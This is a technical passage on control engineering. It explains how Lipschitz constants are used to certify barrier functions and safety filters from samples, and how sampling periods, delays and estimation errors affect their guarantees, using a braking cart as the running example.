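The filter by Kostelac and colleagues applies its Lipschitz check to each command while the machine runs. A designer can also use a Lipschitz constant before deployment to conclude from a finite number of tests that a set is invariant or that a barrier function is valid. The conclusion is only as reliable as the constant, and finding a reliable constant is often the hardest part.

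### Covering a region with samples

Let g(x) be a quantity that must never be negative, such as the value of h one sampling period after the backup controller acts in state x. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L, and tests show that g is at least γ at every sampled state. The number γ is the slack. Then g is non-negative at every state within γ/L of a sample. To prove this, take a state x at a distance r ≤ γ/L from a sample s:

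g(x) ≥ g(s) − L·r

≥ γ − L·(γ/L) = 0.

If every state in a region is that close to some sample, the condition holds in the whole region.

With L = 10 and γ = 0.1, each sample covers a radius of 0.01. If the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable, each sample covers a small cube with sides of 0.02. Covering a cube with sides of length 1 then takes 50 samples per dimension, which is 2,500 samples in two dimensions and about 310 million in five.

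Ordinary straight-line distance requires more samples because each sample covers a ball, and balls leave gaps between them. The grid therefore has to be finer by a factor of √n in n dimensions. The same cube needs about 5,000 samples in two dimensions and 17.6 billion in five.

For the cart, full braking keeps h constant, so the slack is zero at the edge of the invariant set and a sample there covers only itself. No finite number of samples can certify this set, although the algebraic proof takes one line. The designer could instead certify the more cautious set computed for brakes of 4 m/s², h = d − v²/8. On the edge of that set at 9 m/s, full braking raises h by 0.22 m in one period. With L ≈ 2.83 for speeds up to 10 m/s, a sample there covers a radius of 0.08. The slack shrinks as the cart slows down, so the designer would have to check the lowest speeds another way.

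### Fewer samples away from the edge

One metre further inside the cautious set, the slack rises from 0.22 to 1.22, so each sample covers a disc of radius 0.43, with about 31 times the area. A uniform grid wastes most of its samples on such states.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, turn this observation into a certification method. They start from a candidate barrier function and a control law, which a filter could use as its backup controller. At every sample, the control law has to achieve

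h(next state) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) + δ,

where α is between 0 and 1 and δ is extra slack. (Their paper uses the opposite sign for h.) The aim is to prove a weaker inequality at every state in the set, h(next state) ≥ (1 − α′)h(x), with α′ between α and 1. This is enough for invariance, since the right-hand side is never negative inside the set.

Let L_h be the constant of the barrier function and L_f that of the machine under its control law. In a layer of the set where h is at least c, no state may be further from a sample than

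r = (δ + (α′ − α)c) / (L_h L_f + (1 − α′)L_h).

The slack δ is available everywhere, while the term with c grows towards the interior. The algorithm divides the set into layers by the value of h, computes r for each layer, and samples each layer only as densely as its r requires. If a sample fails the test, the designer can add it to the training data and train a new barrier function.

The numerical example is a simulated nonlinear oscillator with two state variables, updated every 0.1 s. Its state must stay outside a disc of radius 0.4 and inside a circle of radius 2.8. The barrier function is a small neural network. The table compares the number of samples needed using one density for the whole set with the number needed using layers.

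| α′ | Layers | Samples, one density | Samples, layered | Time, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32 | 2,788,210 | 273,676 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 20 | 2,294,426 | 139,697 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 11 | 2,064,837 | 111,581 | 5.7 s |

Layering reduces the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 18. In the first row, the formula allows a distance of about 0.003 at the edge and 0.04 in the innermost layer. More layers take more time, because the program draws points from a larger, simpler region and discards those outside the layer. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method was tested only on this system.

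A grid gives a certificate without any probability, provided the constants are right. Mulagaleti and Del Prete also allow random samples. If N random states in a layer all pass the test, then with confidence 1 − θ the share of the layer that would fail is at most

7 ln(2/θ) / (3(N − 1)).

For N = 10,000 and θ = 0.001 this is 0.18%. A patch that small cannot contain a large disc, so every failing state should be close to a passing one, and the Lipschitz constants limit how much the barrier condition can change between the two. With q layers, the overall confidence is (1 − θ)^q, or 96.8% for θ = 0.001 and 32 layers. The paper doesn't state the θ behind the counts in the table. This confidence refers to the random draw of samples. Unless that draw was unrepresentative, the barrier condition holds at every state in the set.

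The step from a small patch to a small disc does not always hold at the outer edge of the set, because a failing patch there could be a half-disc. In two dimensions, its centre would be √2 times as far from the nearest passing state as the formula allows. Denser sampling near the edge should fix this.

The estimate of L_f is a more serious weakness. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use the steepest slope among many random pairs of states, which gives 1.43. They acknowledge that this is a lower bound, but the proof needs an upper bound. If the true value were 2, the allowed distance in the first row would be about a fifth smaller, and the certificate would need roughly 1.6 times as many samples. They consider estimating these constants outside the scope of their work.

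### Certificates that hold with a probability

Scenario methods treat each sample as a random scenario and bound the probability that a new scenario will violate the condition. They need far fewer samples because they don't have to cover every state.

*Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses whole trajectories as scenarios. For the cart, a designer would draw, say, 1,000 starting states at random, run the cart with its filter from each, and train a neural network on these runs to act as the barrier function. The method tracks which runs influenced the result. If training on only a few of the runs would produce the same network, the others serve as an independent test, and the bound on the risk is low.

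The guarantee involves two probabilities. The risk level ε is an upper bound on the probability that a new run violates the certificate's conditions, and the confidence 1 − β is the minimum probability of drawing training runs for which that bound holds. With ε = 1.5% and a confidence of 99%, there is at least a 99% chance that no more than 1.5% of new runs violate the conditions. A violation doesn't always lead to a crash, since the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The guarantee covers only new runs whose starting states come from the same distribution as in training, so the 1.5% no longer applies if the cart later starts its trips at higher speeds.

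On a jet engine model with two state variables, Rickard and colleagues reached about this risk level with 99% confidence, using 1,000 trajectories and six minutes of computing. In their comparison, an earlier method by Nejati and others, which uses Lipschitz constants and pairs of successive states, needed 257,149 pairs and 85 minutes for the same confidence, but its certificate covered all trajectories. On a system with four state variables, they calculated that the earlier method would need at least 10¹⁹ samples and still have practically no confidence. Their own method reached 99.999% confidence with 100 trajectories, but at a risk level of 21%, which is far too high for a safety filter.

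Lipschitz constants play a part here too. The computer records each trajectory only at certain times, and the barrier condition must also hold in between. Rickard and colleagues therefore tighten the condition by

t̄·M_f·(M_B L_f + M_f L_B).

Here t̄ is the longest gap between recordings, and M_f and L_f are the largest value and the Lipschitz constant of the state's rate of change. M_B and L_B are the corresponding quantities for the gradient of the barrier function. In the four-variable system, one variable changes at the rate 0.01√|x₁|. The slope of this function grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero, so L_f is infinite in any region that contains x₁ = 0. The theorem then gives no guarantee for the times between recordings.

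Random disturbances add a third kind of probability. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) consider systems whose model and disturbances are both unknown. They look for a barrier function that, on average over the disturbance, rises only slowly at each step. This slow rise limits the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

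Their first example has three connected rooms that start at 17 to 18 °C and must not reach 29 °C within 15 minutes. They sampled 6 million states and simulated 400 random disturbances for each, 2.4 billion transitions in total. They concluded with 99% confidence that, from every allowed starting temperature, the rooms have at least an 80% chance of staying below 29 °C under the random disturbances of the next 15 minutes. The 99% confidence means that if a designer repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, at most 1% of the repetitions would produce a wrong safety bound.

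The certificate again ends with a covering argument. The sampled conditions hold with a slack of 0.46, and the samples leave a distance of 0.263 uncovered, so the certificate is valid if 0.263·L ≤ 0.46. Salamati and colleagues estimate L = 1.5 from data, which satisfies this inequality, but any value above 1.75 would violate it.

The theorem requires a Lipschitz constant that holds for every condition on the barrier function, including those on its values in the starting and unsafe regions. The published barrier function is a quadratic polynomial whose slope is about 4.7 per degree when all three rooms are at 30 °C. With L = 4.7, the test clearly fails. The certificate may still be valid, since the conditions that involve only the polynomial can be checked by algebra, but the published calculation doesn't establish that it is.

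### Deriving the constant from a model

If the designer has a differentiable model, L is the largest size of its derivative in the working region, provided the straight line between any two states in the region stays inside it. The constant of 2 for the cart's stopping distance came from this calculation.

For longer formulas, it's easier to bound each part separately. If one function feeds into another, the product of their Lipschitz constants is a valid constant for the combination. Salamati and colleagues use this to derive a bound for quadratic barrier functions xᵀPx, where P is a matrix of coefficients. The bound is proportional to the norm of P, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. But the optimisation that chooses P needs the Lipschitz constant L as an input, so the procedure is circular. They avoid this by capping the norm of P, solving the problem, and raising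 the cap if no solution exists.

### Bounds for neural networks

A neural network also has a known formula, but the formula may have millions of terms. A tiny example shows how the methods differ. Let ReLU(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and take the network

u = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

Its output rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1 and is constant elsewhere, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

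The quickest method multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. A ReLU never enlarges a difference between two inputs, so the product is a valid bound. Here both matrices have norm √2, so the bound is 2, twice the true value. It is too high because the two ReLU terms have opposite signs and cancel when both are active, which the product of norms doesn't reflect. These errors multiply with depth, so if ten such blocks in a row each overestimate by a factor of 2, the bound is about 1,000 times too high.

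LipSDP, which Fazlyab and others published in 2019, uses more information about the network. It searches for the smallest constant that follows from the weights and the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns form a matrix. For the tiny network it gives exactly 1. On larger networks the upper bound is still valid but may not be exact, and finding it requires a lot of computation because the matrix grows with the number of neurons.

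Exact methods use the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active. The tiny network has four patterns of active and inactive neurons. Three can occur, with slopes of 0, 1 and 0, so the constant is 1. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. LipBaB, one of the tools Rickard and colleagues refer readers to, uses branch and bound. It computes a rough bound for a group of patterns and discards the group if the steepest slope cannot be in it.

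The designer can also choose the constant before training, which avoids having to calculate it later. If the training procedure rescales every weight matrix to a norm of at most 1, the network's constant is at most 1, and multiplying the output by 3 raises this bound to 3. However, rescaling makes the network less responsive. In the tiny network, it divides both matrices by √2, and the steepest slope falls to 0.5 although the limit allows 1.

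The effect of a loose bound depends on where the bound enters the calculation. For the cart, a policy with constant L_p gives the closed loop (the cart together with its policy) a constant of about 1.05 + 0.1·L_p, where 0.1 is the sampling period. Raising the bound on the policy from 1 to 2 therefore raises the closed-loop constant only from 1.15 to 1.25. Raising it from 1 to 1,000 gives a closed-loop constant of about 101, which in two dimensions would multiply the number of samples by more than 7,000.

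### Estimating the constant from data

Without a model, a designer can estimate the Lipschitz constant L by measuring many slopes and taking the largest. Without measurement noise, this estimate can never exceed L, so any error makes it too low, which is unsafe. Suppose the designer tests the cart's stopping distance at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 m/s. The steepest measured slope, between 8 and 9 m/s, is 1.7 m per m/s, but the true constant for speeds up to 10 m/s is 2. Noise can push the estimate either way. If each stopping distance is off by up to 5 cm, the slope between two tests 0.1 m/s apart can be wrong by 1 m per m/s.

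*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) estimates the whole distribution of the observed slopes to find its upper end, instead of multiplying the largest slope by a safety factor. It rejects a common family of overestimates made by such multiplication, named after Strongin, as "provably unreliable".

The most common correction comes from extreme value theory, which studies how the largest value in a sample behaves. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), which calls the Lipschitz constant critical prior knowledge for its own method, describes the procedure:

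1. Draw n pairs of recorded transitions and keep the largest slope.
2. Repeat this m times, which gives m largest slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them.
4. Use the fitted distribution's upper end as the estimate of L.

The upper end, which serves as the estimate, can exceed the largest observed slope. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) chooses the distribution using a theorem by Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko. If the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum converges as the sample grows, the limit belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has an upper end. The slopes of a Lipschitz function are bounded, so the paper concludes that this family is the right one.

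That conclusion doesn't always hold, because some bounded quantities have maxima that approach the Gumbel family instead, and others have no such limit. For example, the slope of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values, so its rescaled maximum has no proper limiting distribution. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a well-known version of the method that samples a network's gradients near one input. CLEVER's theory has this problem for ReLU networks.

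*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) checks the reverse Weibull fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the fitted distribution with the data. It uses the standard error of the fit to set an estimate that should exceed L with a chosen probability. This is better practice, but passing the test shows only that the data don't clearly contradict the fit, and the probability is correct only if the samples are large enough for the theory to apply.

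Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies*, use such an estimate in a covering argument for networks with an unlimited number of parts, such as rooms in a building. They certify each part separately and combine the results, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially only with the size of one part. They claim that their correctness guarantee holds with certainty. However, they assume in a footnote that the Lipschitz constants are accurate, while their own lemma shows that the estimates converge to the true values only as the number of samples goes to infinity and the distance between paired samples goes to zero.

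One of their estimates can be checked by hand. The barrier function for each room, whose temperature x lies between 10 and 13 °C, is 0.0153x⁴ − 0.7x² − 0.7. Its slope is largest at 13 °C, where it equals 116.2564, which matches the published estimate to four decimal places. This is encouraging, but a smooth function of one variable is an easy case. The other constant, 55.5, can't be checked this way because it depends on the unknown dynamics.

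### What data alone cannot show

No number of samples can give an upper bound on L without further assumptions. Suppose tests at every centimetre of a 10 m track all return the same value. A constant function fits the data, but so does one with a dip 2 mm wide and 0.2 deep between two test points, which has a slope of 200. A narrower dip of the same depth would also fit, and its slope could be arbitrarily steep. According to *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026), the same is true of noisy data, which can give a lower confidence bound on L but no upper one if some inputs remain unsampled.

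The missing assumption can be a limit on how fast the slope changes. If the designer knows that the slope of the cart's stopping distance changes by at most 0.2 for every 1 m/s, the five tests are enough. The average slope of 1.7 between 8 and 9 m/s must equal the true slope at some speed in that range. Even if that speed is 8 m/s, the slope at 10 m/s is at most 1.7 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.1, slightly above the true 2. But like L, the figure of 0.2 can't be found from the data and has to come from physics, here from the fact that the brakes always reach 5 m/s².

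A designer who has only an estimate of a Lipschitz constant can still check how much the result depends on it. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) suggests varying the constants to see which ones strongly affect the result, and studying those more closely. Of the certificates for the two buildings, the one by Zaker and colleagues would still hold if the constant for the unknown dynamics were 50 times as large as estimated, but the one by Salamati and colleagues fails if L is 17% larger.

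### Local constants

A global constant must hold across the whole region, so it is set by the steepest point. The cart's h has a constant of 2.24 for speeds up to 10 m/s, but only 1.02 for speeds up to 1 m/s. In two dimensions the number of samples grows with L², so a designer who uses a separate constant for low speeds needs only about a fifth as many samples there. Separate constants also reduce the number of samples needed for a neural network that is steep in one corner of its input space and flat elsewhere.

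A local constant is valid only in its own region. If a disc around a low-speed sample extends beyond 1 m/s, the constant of 1.02 does not apply to the part above that speed. The designer therefore has to cut off each disc at the border of its region or compute the constant for a slightly larger region.

A network's local Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm near a given input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that CLEVER estimates this constant to judge how far an input can move before a classifier's predicted class changes. Like global estimates, local estimates from samples can miss a steep spot between the samples.

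### Systems without a finite constant

Some systems have no Lipschitz constant, local or global. Suppose two carts are rolling towards the wall at 1 m/s, 1 mm apart, and a cart that hits the wall bounces back at half its speed. One cart hits the wall just before the next update, and the other has not quite reached it. At the update, the first is moving away from the wall at 0.5 m/s and the second is still moving towards it at 1 m/s. A 1 mm difference in position has become a 1.5 m/s difference in velocity, a slope of 1,500 per second. If the carts are 0.1 mm apart, the slope is 15,000 per second, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Walking robots have the same problem whenever a foot strikes the ground, as do robot hands when they touch an object.

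The usual solution is to divide the motion into phases, such as before and after the impact, and to use a separate constant for each phase and for the jump between them. This can also fail when the contact is gentle. Under full braking, a cart with a negative h hits the wall at a speed of √(10·|h|), which is 1 m/s if it is 10 cm short of stopping distance and 0.1 m/s if it is 1 mm short. The impact speed changes continuously with h, but its slope at h = 0 is infinite, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds near that point.

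A switching filter also makes the closed loop discontinuous, because its command jumps at the edge of the safe set. The designer can avoid this problem by certifying only the backup controller, as in the example with the cautious set. This is enough because the filter checks each of the policy's commands separately before passing it.

The largest slope in a finite sample is always finite, so an estimate from data does not directly show when L is infinite. A practical test is to repeat the estimate with pairs of points that are closer together. For a smooth function, the largest slope levels off. If it roughly doubles each time the distance halves, the function probably has a jump, which would make the fitted upper end meaningless.

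## Safety between control updates and the smoothness of the filter

The proof behind barrier functions assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a real computer holds each command constant for a sampling period.

With α = 20 per second, the inequality allows the cart any command up to +5 m/s² in its present state, so the filter passes the policy's +1. While the computer holds this command,

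h(t) = 0.9 − 10.8t − 0.6t².

A filter that ran continuously would intervene after 33 ms, when h has fallen to 0.54 m, and brake harder as h approached zero. The sampled filter does not act until 100 ms, when h is −0.186 m and the cart can no longer stop before the wall.

Part of the problem is that α is too large for the sampling period. The inequality lets h fall at a rate of αh, and at that rate h would lose αT times its value in one period. Here αT = 2, so the filter permits a loss of twice the distance the cart has to spare. Keeping αT at or below 1 prevents this, but it isn't enough in general, because h can start to fall faster while the computer holds the command.

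### A margin for the held command

A Lipschitz constant can cover this change. Write the barrier inequality as B(x, u) ≥ 0, with B = dh/dt + αh. Suppose B changes by at most L_B times the change in the state, and the state never changes faster than Δ. Within one period the state moves at most ΔT from the last measured state x_k, so

B(x(t), u) ≥ B(x_k, u) − L_B·Δ·T.

If the filter demands B(x_k, u) ≥ L_B·Δ·T at each update, the original inequality holds until the next one. In terms of h, the new condition is

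dh/dt ≥ −αh + L_B·Δ·T.

The margin only lowers the number c in the inequality a·u ≤ c, so the half-space formula still gives the closest command.

For the cart, B is the sum of −v, −vu/5 and 20h. For speeds up to 10 m/s, their Lipschitz constants are 1, 1 and 44.7, which add up to L_B = 46.7. With Δ = 11.2, the margin is 52 m/s. Full braking, the cart's best option, makes dh/dt zero, so the cart needs 20h ≥ 52, or 2.6 m to spare, but it has only 0.9 m. A larger α hardly helps, because L_B grows with it. The required distance never falls below 2.5 m, the same as the crude margin calculated earlier from the Lipschitz constant of h.

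### How much the published margins give away

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several such margins. An older one bounds the distance the state can travel with an exponential of a Lipschitz constant times T. They replace the exponential with ΔT, which gives the margin above. This reduces the cart's margin only from 58 to 52, but the reduction is much larger for a machine with a large Lipschitz constant. One of their test systems is a unicycle, a simple model of a vehicle that can turn but not slide sideways. Its published margins imply a Lipschitz constant of about 1,140. With T = 0.1, the exponential margin is 1.3 × 10⁵⁰, while the newer margin is 570.

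They also calculate the largest change in B over the states the machine can reach within one period. This avoids multiplying separate worst cases that may never occur together.

Their best margin drops the requirement that the barrier inequality hold between updates and protects only h itself. Let η be a bound on how negative the second derivative of h can get while the computer holds the command. The filter demands

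dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)·h + ½ηT

at each update, where γ is between 0 and 1. After a time t within the period, h is then at least

(1 − γt/T)·h(x_k) + ½ηt(T − t),

and neither term can be negative.

The second derivative of the cart's h is −u(1 + u/5), which reaches its minimum of −10 at u = +5, so η = 10. With γ = 1, the filter allows commands up to −0.28 m/s², while the exact limit is 0. The cart can come within 5 cm of the edge of its safe set, instead of only within 2.6 m. This loss is also proportional to T², so halving the sampling period divides it by four.

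The spacecraft has to turn while keeping an instrument pointed away from the sun. The following figures show how much of the safe set each method gives up, in units of h. For the first three methods, they are the lowest values that any choice of α could approach.

| Margin based on | Unicycle, T = 0.1 | Unicycle, T = 0.01 | Spacecraft, T = 0.1 | Spacecraft, T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of a Lipschitz constant | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 9.8 | 0.23 |
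| Lipschitz constant times distance | 0.54 | 0.054 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Largest change over reachable states | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.81 | 0.082 |
| Second derivative | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

In simulation, the unicycle had to pass through a gap 0.3 units wide, and it did so only with the second-derivative margin. With either margin based on Lipschitz constants, it had already turned away from its target in an easier test with a single obstacle.

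Breeden and colleagues also describe local versions, which use only the states reachable from the current one. These are less cautious, but in the tests, computing them involved a maximisation at every update, which a lightweight filter is supposed to avoid. The designer can compute the global versions in advance.

A margin can also leave the filter without an allowed command. Within 5 cm of the edge, even full braking fails the cart's new condition, so the filter needs a fallback there. A barrier function with some slack, such as the more cautious h = d − v²/8, can avoid this. Full braking then raises h at a rate of v/4, and η is 11.25. At the edge of the set, the condition requires v/4 ≥ ½ηT, which holds above 2.25 m/s for T = 0.1 s. Below that speed, the designer needs a shorter period or a separate argument.

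### Checking the states the machine can reach

The idea of checking reachable states comes from *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020). Their filter accepts a command only if the barrier inequality holds at every state the machine could reach within the control period under any allowed command. It gets its invariant set by simulating a backup controller, and it applies that controller's command if no command passes the check.

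Singletary and colleagues tested the filter in a detailed simulation of a Segway that had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point, with noisy sensors. A standard barrier filter kept it there at 40 updates per second but not at 20. The version that checked reachable states kept it safe. They don't report the size of their margin, so the best available comparison is the third row of the table, which adapts their idea to ordinary barrier functions.

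Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, object to margins altogether. The constants are hard to estimate, overestimates make the filter very cautious, and the remedy of updating faster may excite vibrations that the model leaves out. Their filter instead predicts the next state with an approximate model and requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − αT)·h(present state),

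here for a linear α term. The simplest such model, Euler's method, moves the cart by −vT and changes its speed by uT. It misses the extra distance ½uT², at most 2.5 cm.

The resulting guarantee, which they call practical safety, is weaker. For any tolerance R, there is a sampling period short enough that the state stays within R of the safe set at the update times. Calculating that period from the theorem requires the same constants that the margins need. In simulations of single and double pendulums, the worst distance outside the safe set shrank once the period was short enough.

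Practical safety also doesn't cover the time between updates. This doesn't matter for the cart and the wall, because h never rises while the computer holds a command, so its lowest value comes at the end of the period. But at 9 m/s the cart covers 0.9 m per period, so it could be in front of a 0.5 m pillar at one update and behind it at the next, and checks at those updates would miss the collision. Taylor and colleagues argue that violations between fast updates are often too small to matter, which is reasonable for a pendulum that briefly exceeds an angle limit but not for thin obstacles.

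### When the command hardly affects h

The cart's inequality has another weakness that no choice of α can fix. At a standstill, a = v/5 is zero, so the inequality holds for every command. Suppose the cart is at rest 2 cm from the wall and the policy outputs +5 m/s². The filter passes the command, and the cart hits the wall 89 ms later at 0.45 m/s, before the next update. A filter that updated continuously could have limited the command as soon as the cart started moving.

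*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect in simulation and on a real quadrotor, with an ellipse as the safe set in both tests. The edge of an ellipse always has points where the command can push the state only along the edge, so a is zero at those points too.

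The simulation updated the command every millisecond. Near one of these points, the filter passed an unsafe command, corrected it sharply at a later update, and then passed another. The policy's output was a constant −0.1, but the filtered command swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the state eventually left the safe set despite the short sampling period.

In the experiment, a small quadrotor had to avoid the floor while the policy asked for 5% of its weight less thrust than it needed to hover. With a sampling period of 0.167 s, the filter's command swung between 14% of the weight below hovering thrust and 37% above it. The quadrotor left its safe set. Brunke and colleagues then tried three remedies:

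- They added a cost that pulls the command towards a backup controller as a approaches zero, with a full switch to the backup when a is almost zero. The swings shrank to between −0.2% and +2% of the weight, and the quadrotor stayed in the safe set.
- They rotated the ellipse by 30°, which moved the troublesome states to places where the quadrotor could pass safely. The swings disappeared. A rotated set may no longer be invariant, so the designer has to verify it again.
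- They replaced the ellipse with a smaller set with five flat sides, none of them parallel to the direction in which the command acts. The swings disappeared, and although the quadrotor briefly left the new set, it stayed inside the original one.

The follow-up by Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, shows that the filter becomes inactive whenever the inequality allows every command within the actuator limits, even if *a* is not exactly zero. For the cart this happens whenever αh ≥ 2v, so raising α makes the filter inactive in more states. The paper also develops the use of several barrier functions into a design method and derives a maximum sampling period for it.

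### Known delays

Delay lengthens the time during which the filter can't correct the machine. Suppose the cart's commands take effect one period late, and the command already sent is 0, so the cart will coast for the next period. A filter that doesn't account for the delay calculates h = 0.9 m and commands another period of coasting. At the next update h is zero and the filter commands full braking, but the cart first coasts for a second period. Braking starts 7.2 m from the wall, and the cart hits it at 3 m/s.

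Singletary and colleagues solve this by storing the commands that have not yet taken effect. At each update, the computer uses the model to predict the machine's state after those commands and applies the filter to that state. For the cart, it predicts 8.1 m and 9 m/s, finds that h will be zero, and orders full braking one period earlier, so the cart stops right at the wall. The inequality keeps its form, and the prediction adds a fixed amount of computation, so the method suits a lightweight filter.

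The proof assumes an accurate model and a known delay that is a whole number of sampling periods. If the delay has to be rounded, the designer can treat the rounding error as extra uncertainty about the state. The machine must also stay safe until the first command arrives. In the Segway simulation, a delay of only 30 ms made the standard filter fail.

During the delay, the machine in effect runs without feedback. If a gust changes its speed, the filter receives the new measurement only after it has fixed the next few commands. The margin must therefore cover the prediction error over the whole delay, and its required size depends on how fast that error grows.

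### Errors over many steps

Suppose two copies of a machine receive the same commands from slightly different states. By the one-step bound used for the interpolation filter, the difference between them grows by at most a factor of 1 + TL per period, where L is the constant of the dynamics. After N periods the bound is

(1 + TL)^N.

For the cart L = 1, so the factor is 1.1 per period and 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 after 50 periods, or 5 s. The true amplification is about 5. If one cart starts 0.01 m/s faster than the other, the speed difference stays constant and the distance between them grows linearly rather than exponentially, reaching 0.05 m after 5 s. The Lipschitz bound is much larger because it assumes that the whole error feeds back into its own growth at every step.

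The bound gets worse if each period also adds a speed error of up to ε. After 50 periods, the bound is about 1,160ε, while the true error is at most 132ε.

Error growth is a strong argument for checking one step and relying on an invariant set for the rest. Over one step, the error grows by a factor of 1.1 before a new measurement replaces the prediction. A filter that simulates one period of the policy's command and 18 periods of braking would have to allow for the same initial error growing by a factor of 1.1¹⁹ ≈ 6.1. An invariant set makes the long simulation unnecessary, but such a set can be hard to find.

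Long predictions are less of a problem when the machine's dynamics shrink errors. Singletary and colleagues add a feedback controller to the Segway so that, according to their linearised analysis, two nearby trajectories under the same added commands never move further apart in a suitable measure of distance. The error factor is then 1 for any number of steps. When the model is linear, as for the cart, a designer can calculate the amplification directly instead of using L.

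### Why the theorem asks for a Lipschitz controller

The standard invariance theorem requires the controller to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that every state has a neighbourhood in which the controller has a finite Lipschitz constant. This ensures that the equations of motion have only one solution from each starting state.

A simpler cart, whose computer sets its speed directly and always chooses √|d|, illustrates what can go wrong. The speed falls to zero at the wall, and the barrier inequality holds with √h in place of αh. From d = 1 m, the cart reaches the wall after 2 s. After that, the equations allow it either to stay there or to pass through the wall along d = −(t − 2)²/4. The slope of √|d| grows without bound as d approaches 0, so the controller has no Lipschitz constant there.

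A sampled filter avoids this problem because its command does not change between updates. The margins by Breeden and colleagues hold even if the filter's command jumps. But the Lipschitz constant determines how strongly sensor noise affects the command. The follow-up by Brunke and colleagues builds on a theorem in which this constant also limits how far the state may move between updates.

A QP filter is locally Lipschitz if the functions in the problem are smooth, a safe command exists at every state, and the vectors a of the active inequalities are linearly independent. Mestres and colleagues use this condition for their formulas with many active-set regions.

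The cart's filter has no finite Lipschitz constant near a standstill at the wall. Its limit on the command is 5(αh/v − 1), whose slope with respect to distance is 5α/v. With α = 5, that slope is 2.8 at 9 m/s but 2,500 at 1 cm/s, where moving the cart by 2.4 mm can change the command from full braking to +1. The linear independence condition fails at a standstill because a shrinks to zero as the cart slows down, and a zero vector doesn't count as linearly independent.

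*Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) describes a similar case. When a unicycle heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle, the steering command drops out of the inequality. Near that heading, the required command can change arbitrarily fast.

Two inequalities can cause the same trouble when they are nearly parallel. Let the policy ask for (1, 0), forwards and sideways, and let two walls at a slight angle s to each other impose

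u₁ ≤ −4.5 and u₁ + s·u₂ ≤ −4.5 − ε.

For ε between 0 and 5.5s², both inequalities are active at the closest safe command, which is (−4.5, −ε/s). The sideways part changes by 1/s for each unit of ε. This rate is 10 for s = 0.1 and 100 for s = 0.01, and it grows without limit as the walls become parallel.

A safe command always exists in this example, since the cart can brake harder. Some papers instead use a weaker condition called regularity. Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2024), in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, choose regular constraints for a power-converter filter to avoid chattering and make its solution Lipschitz. Their definition, stated for the safe set, requires a single direction that leads away from all the edges the state touches. The two walls pass the corresponding test for commands, because braking harder helps with both,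 but the filter still has no finite Lipschitz constant. A designer who relies on regularity should therefore also check for inequalities that become parallel.

### The constant for linear systems

For linear dynamics, an affine policy (one that is linear apart from a constant) and barrier functions with constant slopes, the vectors a don't depend on the state. The slope of the control law in each active-set region then follows directly from the formula by Mestres and colleagues. Let the dynamics be dx/dt = Fx + Gu, the policy u_p = Kx + k, and each barrier function h_i = p_i·x + q_i. The slope of the filter in the region with active set I is the matrix

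M_I = K − A_Iᵀ(A_I A_Iᵀ)⁻¹(A_I K − C_I),

where A_I contains the vectors a of the active inequalities as rows, and C_I contains the rows p_iᵀ(F + α·1), with 1 the identity matrix. If the working region is convex, the filter's constant is at most the largest norm of M_I over all the active sets that occur.

The cart's curved safe set doesn't fit this formula, but one of the straight pieces from the blending filter does: h = d − 1.75v + 7.65. If the policy always asks for +1, then K = 0, and the slope is zero where the filter is inactive. Where it is active, the command is

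u = (α·d − (1.75α + 1)·v + 7.65α) / 1.75.

The constant is 1.7 for α = 1, 6.3 for α = 5 and 23.5 for α = 20. A filter that intervenes later has to change the command more abruptly.

The theorem in the follow-up by Brunke and colleagues uses this constant, L, to limit how far the state may move between control updates. If the filter enforces h ≥ δ instead of h ≥ 0, and M is the largest size of a, the limit is αδ/(LM). For α = 5 and the cart's fastest movement of 1.12 per period, δ has to be about 2.4 m. This is close to the earlier margin of 2.6 m because both calculations multiply worst cases.

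### Chattering and limits on the command's rate

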